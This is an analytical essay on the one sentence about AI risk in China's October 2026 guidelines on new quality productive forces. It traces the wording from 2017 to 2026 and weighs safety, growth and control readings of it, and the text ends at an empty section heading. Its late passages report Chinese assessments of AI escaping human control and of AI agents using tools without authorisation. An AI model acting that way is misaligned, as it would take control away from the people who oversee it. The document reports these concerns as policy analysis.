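# AI monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in China's October 2026 guidelines

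## The October 2026 guidelines and their sentence on AI risk

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), in English the Opinions of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council on Developing New Quality Productive Forces. The guidelines are an economic policy document, and nearly all of their text concerns research, industry, energy, finance and skills. One sentence, at the end of the tenth of 19 numbered tasks, addresses the dangers of artificial intelligence. It calls for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". The sentence has the authority of the top of both Party and government, and it is short enough that China's intention could be read as the start of a national safety system for AI, a routine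 caution inside a plan for growth, or a further extension of state control.

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in 2023. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for the labour, tools and materials a society uses to produce things. China Daily's *The ABCs of new quality productive forces* (2024) describes the new kind as advanced productivity, led by innovation and freed from traditional growth models. In the guidelines, the term covers robots, biomedicine, quantum technology and fusion energy, and the modernisation of older industries such as mining and textiles. The guidelines followed three years of speeches and local experiments. CCTV's *如何点燃创新引擎 以新质生产力擘画高质量发展新蓝图* (2026), a programme on the state broadcaster, presented them as the first national policy road map for the idea.

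The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, explained the timing in an interview it released the same day, which the newspaper Beijing News reprinted as *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026). The unnamed official said the leadership wanted to turn Xi's statements into instructions for action, steer the five-year plan that began in 2026, and correct mistakes that local governments had made in Xi's name, such as chasing fashionable industries while neglecting their existing factories. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), 28 of the plan's 109 major projects serve to develop new quality productive forces.

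### The standing of "opinions"

"Opinions" (*yijian*, 意见) are a fixed type of official document in China and carry more weight than the English word suggests. The 2012 *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, as reproduced by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, list 15 types of document and assign each a use. Issuers use opinions to put forward views on an important question and ways of handling it. They use orders to promulgate administrative regulations or announce major compulsory measures. Neither type is a law in the strict sense, which only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can pass. The regulations also allow Party and government bodies of equal rank to issue a document jointly when necessary, but not on work that is the responsibility of only one of them. A joint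 heading therefore indicates that both Party organs and ministries have to act on the subject.

Such documents are binding through the chain of command, and hardly at all through the courts. In *论党政机关联合制定文件的司法适用*, Fan Ying (2024) examined how Chinese judges treat joint Party–government documents. Fan counted 825 that the central leadership and its general offices had issued by the end of 2022, then searched court databases for cases involving joint documents from any level of government and found 1,322 judgments. None of these judgments was based directly on such a document. Litigants in 135 cases asked the court to review a document's legality, but no court did so.

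Such opinions have had large effects despite their weak standing in court. In 2021 the two general offices issued opinions on reducing homework and private tutoring, which left tutoring schools unable to deliver lessons they had already sold. Fan reports that when disputes over customers' contracts reached a district court in Shaanxi province, the court accepted the new policy as a change of circumstances. Opinions can also test a policy before it is written into law. Joint documents on electricity reform and on "river chiefs" (officials responsible for the state of a waterway) preceded matching amendments to the electricity and water pollution laws.

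A broad document normally needs a further step before it affects anyone outside government. Fan explains that administrative agencies have to turn general guidance into rules specific enough to carry out, and that provinces and cities issue their own versions. The same thing happened around the July 2023 joint opinions on private business. Chen and Yan, in *进一步激发民营经济发展活力*, an interview with the NDRC on that document, describe major central documents since 2012 and the measures that various authorities had issued to implement them. For the October guidelines, the NDRC has told regions and ministries to treat implementation as a "major political task". Xinhua's *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026) kept that phrase in its shortened version of the interview. Zhu Weixin (2026), in *全面实施“人工智能+”！这份关于新质生产力的《意见》印发*, a report for Southern Metropolis Daily, adds that the official wanted this done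 together with the five-year plan and its sector plans, the reforms the Party had already adopted, and a clean-up of hasty and duplicate industrial projects.

### Task 10 and its last sentence

The guidelines have seven parts. The first sets out principles, the last deals with implementation, and the five in between contain the 19 tasks. Xinhua's *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026) summarises these five groups of tasks as five kinds of innovation. Tasks 1 to 5 concern science and technology, 6 to 10 the use of new technology in industry, 11 to 13 green development and energy, 14 to 17 the reform of institutions, markets and finance, and 18 and 19 the training and movement of skilled people.

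Task 10 is headed "Fully implement the 'AI Plus' initiative". The State Council set out AI Plus in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. In the first of the task's four sentences, the leadership asks for AI to transform traditional industries and for faster adoption of connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. The second concerns research and the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The third provides for national pilot bases, where companies can try AI in real industrial settings before they buy it at scale. Liu Zhenzhong, an NDRC researcher, told CCTV that these bases would address the difficulty and expense of putting AI to work. The financial news site Wallstreetcn carried the CCTV report in *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*.

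The fourth sentence, which has 28 Chinese characters, is the one on risk. Its first half gives the means, "build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系), and its second half gives the goal, "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控). Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, and the word for "system" (*tixi*) appears only once, after all three items, so the leadership may mean three systems or one system with three parts. Xinhua's English version uses the plural. Xi had already used this wording in April 2025 at a Politburo study session, where the Party's top leaders hear experts on a single subject.

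The Central Committee and the State Council do not define any of the three systems. In ordinary regulatory use, technology monitoring (*jishu jiance*) means continually observing and testing AI systems and their capabilities to detect danger. The Chinese phrase can mean either monitoring technology or using technology to monitor. An institute that tests new models for skill at breaking into computer networks is monitoring a technology, while a company that runs software to scan a chatbot's answers for forbidden content is monitoring by technical means.

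Risk warning (*fengxian yujing*) means telling authorities, companies or the public about a danger before or as it causes harm. The syllable *yu* means "in advance", which is why Xinhua's English version uses "early risk warning". Emergency response (*yingji xiangying*) means prepared steps for reporting, containing and recovering from an AI incident. The most important part is deciding beforehand who receives the report, who can order a service offline, and how the people who depend on it will manage in the meantime.

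The guidelines list monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in the order they would happen during an incident. Suppose hospitals across a province use the same AI model to check prescriptions, and an update makes it miss a dangerous combination of drugs. Monitoring would be the tests or error reports that reveal the fault. The warning would go to the hospitals, the developer and the health authorities. The response would be to withdraw the update, return to manual checks and trace the patients whose prescriptions the faulty version had checked. If monitoring misses the fault, neither the warning nor the response can happen.

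The three adjectives in the second half are *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong*. *Anquan*, which has no single English equivalent, covers both safety (protection against accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers, hostile powers and, in Chinese official usage, threats to the political order). Within a few paragraphs, Xinhua's English report translates it as "security" where the leadership asks for a balance between development and *anquan*, and as "safe" where it asks for *anquan* AI. Both translations are reasonable, but an English reader cannot tell that the Chinese word is the same. An official who wants AI to be *anquan* may be thinking of a prescription checker that makes no dangerous mistakes, or of a chatbot that produces nothing the Party regards as subversive, and may see no need to distinguish the two.

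*Kekao*, "reliable", is the least contested of the three terms. It means that the system does what its makers intend and keeps doing so when conditions change. *Kekong*, "controllable", means that someone can direct, restrict or stop the system, but the formula does not specify who. The word has another meaning in industrial policy. In the NDRC's interview, it also appears in the compound *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", in a passage on basic hardware and software for AI. There the concern is dependence on foreign suppliers, not the behaviour of AI systems.

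AI risk comes up once more in task 15, on market regulation, where the leadership calls for stronger governance of "artificial intelligence, biology and other fields" without giving details. The clause follows market access rules and action against monopolies. But the leadership then tells regulators to work together across departments, rely more on data, and lighten the burden on companies by making fewer on-site inspections.

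### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence on the three systems names no responsible body and sets no deadline, budget or penalty. It also sets no threshold of capability, user numbers or incident size at which a duty would begin. Any legal duty has to come from other rules.

Several agencies could plausibly do the work:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI.
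- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry.
- National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes the country's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI safety standards.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.
- The NDRC has been the State Council's voice on new quality productive forces: one of its deputy directors reported on them to the national legislature in June 2025, according to NPC Observer's *State Council's June 2025 Report* (2025).

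Some of these gaps are normal for this kind of document. None of the other 18 tasks has a deadline or a budget, including those on semiconductors and schools, so the missing budget is not good evidence that the leadership is indifferent to AI risk. But "build systems" is less specific than the measures in some other tasks. In task 4 the leadership asks for a reserve system for company research funds and a larger tax deduction for research spending. In task 12 it asks for a cap on both the total and the intensity of carbon emissions, and in task 15 for better rules on punitive damages in intellectual property cases.

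Task 7 is a closer comparison. It covers commercial spaceflight and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, which the leadership wants to develop "on the premise of ensuring safety". The wording makes safety a condition of growth in those industries. Task 10 places no such condition on the push to apply AI across all industries, and presents the three systems as additional work to be done alongside that push.

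### Coordination, sanctions and bubbles

In the last part of the guidelines, the leadership gives coordination to two bodies, the NDRC and the Office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which is the staff of the Party commission that sets economic policy. Their duties include theoretical research, strategic planning, coordination across regions and departments, and "tracking, monitoring and evaluation". The Chinese word for monitoring, *jiance*, is also used in task 10, but here it refers to tracking the progress of the whole policy, from grain yields to doctoral training. The passage does not say who is responsible for monitoring AI. Both bodies are economic planners, and the passage gives them no role in testing AI models or handling incidents.

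The same part contains the only threat of punishment for officials. The leadership forbids them to misuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces, and promises to hold them seriously accountable where headlong rushes and blind investment cause major losses. The Chinese list ends in *deng* ("and so on"), so it could cover other conduct. But its examples all concern wasted money, and it doesn't mention officials who let a dangerous AI system into use or ignore a warning about one. A provincial leader reading the guidelines would therefore see more personal risk in a wasteful investment than in an unsafe AI system.

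The warnings about bubbles reflect this economic worry. Officials must not drift from the real economy into speculation, pursue size for its own sake or inflate bubbles, and they must not let old industries collapse before new ones can replace them. In the interview, the NDRC's official more bluntly criticised copycat projects, local governments that pick the same future industries as their neighbours, and "burning money". Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate for such excess, but these warnings concern overinvestment, which a country could avoid while still deploying unsafe systems.

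### The NDRC's explanation

The 9 October interview is the closest thing to an official commentary on the sentence. Asked why the guidelines give AI Plus such prominence, the official gave three reasons, according to Beijing News. First, AI is a strategic technology, and China's chance to benefit from the current industrial revolution depends on it. Second, AI is a core support for modern industry. Third, bringing AI to commercial scale is long and complicated work that has to advance on four fronts.

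Safety is the fourth and last of these, after technical breakthroughs, the supply of computing power, data and talent, and large-scale application. The same official said that science and technology were placed first among the five groups of tasks to stress their importance. If the same reasoning applies here, safety's position suggests a lower priority. But the order could also be an accident of drafting, or follow a logical sequence from invention through use to safeguards.

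On safety, the official went further than the guidelines, which present the three systems on their own. The official said China should build these systems and also speed up work on laws and regulations, policies, norms for the use of AI and ethical principles. Elsewhere in the interview, on the balance between development and *anquan*, the official called technology a possible source of risk as well as a tool of development, and asked for early study of hidden dangers in ethics, data security and industry. The official named no agency and gave no date for any of this work.

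Few readers of the main Chinese-language state media would have seen the passage unless they opened the full text. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the guidelines mentions AI Plus but omits the sentence on risk, while its English report, written for readers abroad, gives the sentence its own paragraph. Xinhua's version of the interview drops the question about AI. People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, reduced the answer to a remark on how AI can upgrade industry in *国家发改委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026). Zhu kept safety as one item in the list of four, without the three systems. Editors had to shorten a long text, so the cuts don't prove that the leadership thought the sentence unimportant, but they do suggest what the editors considered newsworthy.

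## How "safe, reliable and controllable" entered Chinese policy

All the wording in the sentence on the three systems comes from Xi Jinping's study session of April 2025, and the phrase at its end had been in government documents since 2017. Specialists on Chinese politics often compare official texts in this way because the leadership reveals little about how it reaches decisions. Its drafters reuse approved phrases with great care, so a word that is added, moved or dropped may reflect a change in policy, though it may also be an accident of drafting.

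### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued the *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Like the October 2026 guidelines, the plan is mostly about research and industry. Near the beginning, the State Council said AI might disrupt the structure of employment, law and social ethics, personal privacy, and the norms of international relations. It then asked officials to take precautions and 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI".

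The Chinese phrase ends with *fazhan* ("development"), so the three adjectives describe the course of the country's AI development. A government could meet that standard with an orderly industry even if some of the industry's products were unsafe or unreliable. When Xi used the phrase a year later, he left out *fazhan*, and the adjectives applied to AI itself.

The 2017 plan also contains early versions of the three systems. In the part on safety supervision, the State Council wanted officials to "build a mechanism for AI safety monitoring and early warning" (构建人工智能安全监测预警机制). This clause comes at the end of a sentence about national security and state secrets. The next sentence is about forecasting and tracking the progress of AI technology, which is closer to what "technology monitoring" now means. Among the measures on law and ethics, the State Council asked for "solutions for emergencies"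 (突发事件的解决方案) involving AI in complex settings.

In some respects the State Council was more concrete in 2017 than the leadership has been since. Its plan was for China to be able to assess the safety of AI and keep it under control by 2025. It wanted regulators to supervise algorithms from design to use, along with safety certification and a testing platform for many fields. It put an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the plan. It also ranked the risks, with employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. It came closest to addressing the fear of machines turning on people when it asked for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化).

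Much of the same vocabulary also describes what AI would do for the government. The State Council wanted AI to help officials with "risk warning and emergency handling" (风险预警、应急处置). It also wanted an AI-based system of monitoring, early warning and control for public security, and police products that would analyse video and recognise people by their bodies or faces. The words recur in 2025 and 2026, again describing monitoring by AI.

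### From Xi's first AI study session to the Third Plenum

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), a translation of the official report, Xi asked for better analysis and prevention of potential risks, protection of the people's interests and national security, and AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the passage just before this, he urged wider use of AI in government services, smart cities and public security.

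Xi gave the formula the authority of the Party's general secretary and tied it to national security in the same sentence. The official report of his speech doesn't mention the monitoring mechanism, early warning or emergency plans that the State Council had proposed a year earlier. It contains only a general call for research, laws and ethical principles. People's Daily still quoted Xi's sentence in June 2026, at the head of an article on how AI is changing the boundaries of national security.

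The formula next appeared in Chinese diplomacy, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other governments that China issued on 20 October 2023. China (2025) later reproduced the Initiative, in Chinese and English, in a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology. The Initiative turns the three adjectives into nouns and adds fairness (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). Governments are to keep raising these qualities in AI technology, but nobody has to guarantee them. Fairness suited an audience of other governments, and elsewhere in the Initiative China objects to bias in data and algorithms and to rich countries using their technological lead to hold others back.

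Two other elements of the Initiative matter for the later texts. One is a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, linked to "rapid and effective response". The other is a request that developers make sure AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), a phrase Xi later used himself.

Chinese diplomats varied the list. The Shanghai Declaration, which a government-backed AI conference issued in July 2024, uses all four nouns near the beginning, but a later passage on sharing test practices changes the order to safe, controllable and reliable. A Chinese plan of September 2024 on helping developing countries with AI returns to the original three. Nothing in these texts suggests that the changes in wording reflected a change in views on safety.

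The Party took a more institutional step in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee that adopted a long decision on reform. In an analysis of Xi's 2025 remarks for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, an anonymous contributor translates the relevant phrase as "constructing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Earlier leaders' statements had mostly described a quality that AI should have, but this one committed the Party to permanent arrangements for checking it. The State Council had already set a similar task in its 2017 plan, under the heading 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "establish an AI safety supervision and assessment system". The fact that a higher body repeated the task suggests that the leadership considered it important and unfinished. Writing soon after the April 2025 session, the ChinaTalk contributor could find no substantive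 result of the 2024 commitment. The one new body they mentioned was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they took to be mainly a place for talking to foreigners.

### The study session of 25 April 2025

Politburo study sessions are carefully staged. According to ChinaTalk, Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set up the format after he became general secretary in 2002. A lecture takes up most of each two-hour session. Party staff help the lecturer tailor it to the leader's priorities, and one professor said his took more than three months to prepare. There can be three dress rehearsals. The public sees neither the lecture nor a transcript of the discussion, only the state news agency's summary of Xi's closing remarks. The summary is therefore a selective record of deliberate remarks.

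The Politburo's study session on 25 April 2025 was its second on AI. The first, in 2018, covered the state of AI development and its trends, while the second was on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision, gave the lecture. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications, and orderly development. Xi's remarks fill six paragraphs. He spoke of China's weaknesses in basic theory, then of chips and software, data and industry, and money and talent, before turning to safety in the fifth paragraph and international cooperation in the sixth.

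In the first of the fifth paragraph's two sentences, Xi said that AI brings opportunities that are 前所未有 and risks and challenges that are 前所未遇. English translators use "unprecedented" for both, but the Chinese phrases differ by one character. The first means that the opportunities have never existed before, and the second means that nobody has encountered the risks before, so past experience may be a poor guide to them. "Unprecedented" is less alarming in context than in an English headline, because Xi mentions the opportunities first and describes them with nearly the same term.

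The second sentence contains the policy. In the Chinese text of *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a bilingual edition by the Washington think tank CSIS, Xi first asks officials to grasp the trends and laws of AI development. He then asks them to move faster on laws and regulations, policies, norms for applications, and ethical principles. Next he lists the systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and he ends with the formula "safe, reliable and controllable".

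The October 2026 guidelines reproduce the last two parts of this sentence exactly but omit the four kinds of rule it also lists. The NDRC's official added those four in the interview of 9 October, repeating what the sentence had said eighteen months earlier rather than announcing anything new.

#### How new was it?

The ChinaTalk contributor thought the passage on risk was the most striking part of the session. They judged it more forward-leaning than Xi's 2018 remarks, and possibly than anything else he had said on the subject, mainly because he called the risks unprecedented and named three things for the state to build. Earlier documents had only included requirements for a supervision system or for "forward-looking" prevention. Monitoring, warning and response are separate jobs, and it is much easier to check whether anybody is doing each of them than whether anybody is doing "prevention".

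This is right as a comparison with 2018. It is less convincing as a comparison with everything before April 2025, because the State Council had already asked for monitoring, early warning and some preparation for emergencies in 2017. Xi brought these together. Monitoring and warning had been one "mechanism" (*jizhi*), and they became separate parts of a "system" (*tixi*), which usually means something larger in Chinese administrative language. Emergency response had been a line in a passage on ethics, and it gained equal standing with the other two. The whole list also came from the general secretary, whom officials have to quote.

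ChinaTalk's contributor also suggested where the wording came from, noting its resemblance to papers that the China AI Safety and Development Association had handed out at the Paris AI summit earlier in 2025. One of the association's aims was to set warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The contributor concluded from this and other signs that the Party's top leaders were listening to safety-minded scholars such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy professor Xue Lan.

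Perhaps they were, but in Xinhua's report Xi named no catastrophe and set no threshold, and the shared vocabulary is common in Chinese administration. The 2026 Five-Year Plan, for example, also provides for monitoring and risk warning on unemployment. Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019, and an official trained in that field would probably divide the work into monitoring, warning and response for a flood, an epidemic or an AI system.

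The choice of lecturers is similar evidence. Gao Wen, who spoke in 2018, later co-authored a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Zheng had warned that AI is a double-edged sword. ChinaTalk's contributor took this as a good sign for China's willingness to manage risk, but noted that Zheng's work on machine vision and robotics closely matches what Xi wants from the AI industry, which would have been reason enough to invite him.

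Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a consultancy's note on the same summary, took the main message to be that AI development is a top priority. Trivium observed that AI was the only subject in science and technology to have had two sessions. Its list of Xi's requests includes regulations and standards, but not the three systems. CSIS put the three systems in the last of its three takeaways, after government support for the industry. Trivium expected a wave of government support, some of which overenthusiastic local officials would waste on local champions. The October 2026 guidelines warn about copycat projects and blind investment, which suggests that the leadership came to share the worry about waste.

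ChinaTalk's contributor was looking for what had changed since 2018 and found the short paragraph on risk the most striking part of the session, because it had changed more than most. Trivium did not mention it. Its analysts wanted to know what local governments would do next, and the paragraphs on chips, procurement and tax were a better guide to that.

### The AI Plus opinions and the Five-Year Plan

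The three systems reached a government policy document within four months. In August 2025, the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on the AI Plus initiative, which CSET translated. Item 14, on security capability, instructs officials to "establish and improve" systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It lists the systems in the same order as Xi did, but the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" doesn't follow them. The phrase is in an earlier passage on global governance, which says China is to work with other countries to assess and respond to the risks of AI applications so that AI's *development* is safe, reliable and controllable. The State Council had also applied the phrase to AI's development in 2017.

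Item 14 has more substance than either Xi's sentence or the one in the October guidelines. The State Council identified four things to protect: models and algorithms, data, infrastructure, and application systems. It also named technical faults, including models whose workings nobody can inspect, hallucinations (confident but false output) and algorithmic bias. It wanted regulators to sort AI uses into categories and grades and treat them accordingly, and industry to police itself under government guidance. In item 13 it asked for better laws and improvements to the existing security assessments and filing procedures.

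Item 14 sets no date by which any of the three systems should work and no measure of whether they do. The State Council did set targets for the spread of AI, with adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The opinions also return to the use of AI for monitoring. The State Council wanted more AI in public security, including for early warning and command decisions, and wanted AI to help maintain "national security" in general.

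In March 2026 the wording entered the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Ministries and provinces base their own plans and much of their spending on this document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, gives the main phrase as "full AI lifecycle risk management", with frameworks for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The newsletter notes that this closely follows Xi's remarks of April 2025.

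The plan's real addition is life-cycle management, under which duties begin before a product reaches the public and continue until its owner withdraws it. Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, wrote in People's Daily in December 2026 that safety requirements should connect a model's development, testing, deployment, operation and retirement, and that high-risk systems should have closer monitoring, audit trails and a human fallback. On this view, a hospital that switches off an old diagnostic model would still have to consider what happens to the patients and data that depended on it. Zhang is a commentator and not a regulator, and the plan is less detailed than his account.

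The planners also wanted to define the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users more clearly, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), which reported on the draft. They wanted stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. They said little about what could go wrong, and the newsletter found only three examples: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Existing regulators already deal with all three. The planners also called for "exploring pathways" towards AGI (or "general AI", since the Chinese term can mean either), but they gave no example of a risk specific to such systems.

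Xi and the State Council had asked for *technology* monitoring, but the planners asked for *safety* monitoring, as the State Council had in 2017. Taken literally, technology monitoring means following what AI can do, dangerous or not, while safety monitoring means looking for faults and harm. But there is little sign that Chinese writers observe the distinction. In the same People's Daily article, Zhang quoted Xi on technology monitoring and a few lines later wrote "safety monitoring" (安全监测) in his own words, without comment.

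### What the repetition shows

| Date | Text | Issued or delivered by | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | 安全、可靠、可控发展 ("safe, reliable and controllable development"); 安全监测预警机制 ("safety monitoring and early-warning mechanism") |
| October 2018 | Study session | Xi Jinping | AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable" |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (safety, reliability, controllability, fairness) |
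| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| April 2025 | Study session | Xi Jinping | 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系，确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (the three systems, then the formula) |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | State Council | The three systems in one item, the formula in another |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Life-cycle risk management; "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" |
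| October 2026 | Guidelines on new quality productive forces | Central Committee and State Council | The same words as in April 2025 |

Between April 2025 and October 2026, Xi's phrase moved from a speech to a State Council document and then to a joint document, gaining authority each time. A speech guides officials but gives no ministry a task, a State Council document instructs the government, and the joint document also instructs the Party. The phrase's content didn't expand, and the October sentence omits the technical faults the State Council had named, the life-cycle management in the Five-Year Plan, and Xi's own request for faster lawmaking. It also doesn't follow a more recent version of the list, from July 2026, in which Xi, according to Xinhua, put laws and regulations ahead of the three systems.

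The higher rank could still have practical effects. A ministry that wants money for a testing centre, or wants to require companies to report incidents, can now cite the two highest authorities in the country. ChinaTalk's contributor gives blockchain as a precedent. MIIT quoted a 2019 study session in its 2021 guiding opinions on the technology, so the follow-up took two years and was another set of opinions.

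Analysts infer policy priorities from wording in several ways, and the texts on AI show the limits of most of them. The simplest is to count mentions. South China Morning Post found 52 mentions of AI in the draft Five-Year Plan, against 11 in the previous plan, while a newsletter on AI safety based its analysis on "all 30 mentions". Neither explains its method, and they may have counted different versions or treated compound terms differently. Both agree that AI had become more prominent. But most of the mentions concern the use and development of AI, so even an agreed total would be weak evidence of the priority given to safety.

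Position in a text is another common but unreliable clue to a topic's importance. The NDRC's official said science and technology came first in the October guidelines because of their importance. But in Zhu's report of the interview, the official explained the five tasks within that group as a logical sequence, from what to do, to who should do it, to what should come of it.

The first appearance of a term is better evidence, because someone had to decide to add it. In March 2026, the newsletter noted that the premier's annual work report mentioned AI governance for the first time, and that the NDRC's report had gone from integrating safety into research to building a framework for preventing and controlling AI risk. The national legislature had also given its research on AI law a separate sentence, whereas the year before it had listed AI among other technologies. The newsletter called this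 a tiny difference and did not predict a comprehensive AI law.

The October sentence repeats earlier language, which makes it much weaker evidence than a first appearance would be. Chinese officials have strong reasons to repeat the general secretary's words whatever they think of them. A drafter can copy Xi's line on AI safety without taking any risk or committing any money, but may have to explain leaving it out. The line would therefore probably appear in a document about AI and growth even if the leadership had given no thought to safety since 2025, so its omission would have been more informative than its inclusion.

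The copying also makes the verb weaker evidence of whether the three systems already existed. Chinese drafters tend to write "build" (*goujian*, 构建) for something new and "improve" (*wanshan*, 完善, or *jianquan*, 健全) for something that exists. The October guidelines call for improving punitive damages in intellectual property cases, which Chinese law already allows, and for building the three AI systems. That would suggest that the leadership believed the systems did not exist in October 2026. But Xi had used "build" in April 2025, and the verb may simply have been copied with the rest of his sentence. The State Council's wording in August 2025, "establish and improve", would fit systems that were partly in place.

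The South China Morning Post notes that since 2022, providers of AI services have had to file with the authorities before offering them to the public. The State Council had wanted China to be able to assess and control AI by 2025, but in April of that year Xi was still asking officials to build the systems for it. The request stayed the same for eight years, so its wording alone doesn't show how much of the work officials had done in that time.

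## Three readings of the provision

The sentence on the three systems repeats earlier wording so closely that people with opposing views of China's intentions can all quote it. Under the safety reading, it begins a national safety system; under the growth reading, it adds a caution to a growth policy; and under the control reading, it extends state control.

The few people who have commented on the October text itself are mostly Chinese officials and experts in state media, and they talk about growth. The arguments for the safety and control readings come from writing about Chinese AI policy in general, nearly all of it older than the guidelines. That writing is good evidence of how Chinese agencies usually behave when they invoke *anquan*, but weak evidence of what the drafters intended in October.

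### A step towards a national safety system

Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, gives the fullest Chinese version of the safety reading in a People's Daily article of 1 December 2026. The article doesn't mention the October guidelines. Zhang starts from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and treats the speech as an instruction to build something.

Zhang sorts the dangers into two groups. The first is faults and abuses in AI systems and their everyday use, such as hallucinations, misuse of data and deepfakes. The second is harm to public safety or ethics when a system goes out of control or someone uses it maliciously. Zhang argues that no single company or ministry can contain these risks because they are hard to see and cross industries and borders.

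If a city let AI dispatch its ambulances, Zhang's proposals for high-risk systems would have the operator test the system before using it and monitor it afterwards. An audit trail would let investigators reconstruct why an ambulance went to the wrong address, and the city would keep enough trained dispatchers to take over if the system failed. Zhang also wants government departments to meet regularly about risks, supervise companies together and hold emergency drills. The drills would let the dispatchers, the developer and the health authority practise switching to manual dispatch before they needed to. Responsibility would extend to specific jobs, and low-risk uses would face lighter rules.

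If ministries wrote all this into regulations, China would have a national AI safety system by any ordinary definition. Zhang supplies some of what the October sentence leaves out, such as what companies must do and which systems need the most attention. But the article only lists what officials and companies should do. Zhang doesn't say which agency would run the drills or what would count as "high-risk". The Party's newspaper would hardly print an interpretation of Xi's words that the leadership found unacceptable, so a demanding one is evidently permissible, but that doesn't mean a ministry has adopted it.

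Outside researchers have better evidence, because they look at what agencies set up. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, follows these agencies in a newsletter. In the spring of 2026, *AI Safety in China #26* covered a new working group on AI safety within TC260, the standards committee. Concordia AI took the group as a sign that safety was becoming a higher priority there and that national standards might come sooner. It suggested checking this by watching whether, and when, the group published an updated plan of the standards it meant to write. The same issue reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, had added frontier risks, the dangers particular to the most capable models, to its safety benchmark.

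In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control over AI and the combination of AI with biology as severe dangers. TC260 also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a year after version 2.0. Creating a working group or a new test takes staff and money, so it supports the safety reading more strongly than another repetition of Xi's phrase does.

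Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, take a similar view. Alex Colville, who disagrees with them, summarises their arguments in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Matt Sheehan argues that the vague official term for AI safety has begun to include concerns common abroad, especially existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Scott Singer points to a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The companies proposed a system for testing models during development. Singer saw a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

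A sceptic can accept that Chinese officials know about severe risks and still deny that they give those risks much priority. Some of the evidence comes from Concordia AI itself. Its *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans might lose control of AGI, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, TC260's report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) is similarly balanced, dealing mainly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. The committee also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, from which Concordia AI inferred "some concern" about loss of human control. The Singapore broadcaster's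 report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

A modest version of the safety reading is therefore easier to defend than an ambitious one. China may well be building a national system to deal with AI products that leak data, malfunction or get hacked. But an agency that shared the think tank's ranking would leave models that resist human control until late.

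### A growth policy with a brief caution

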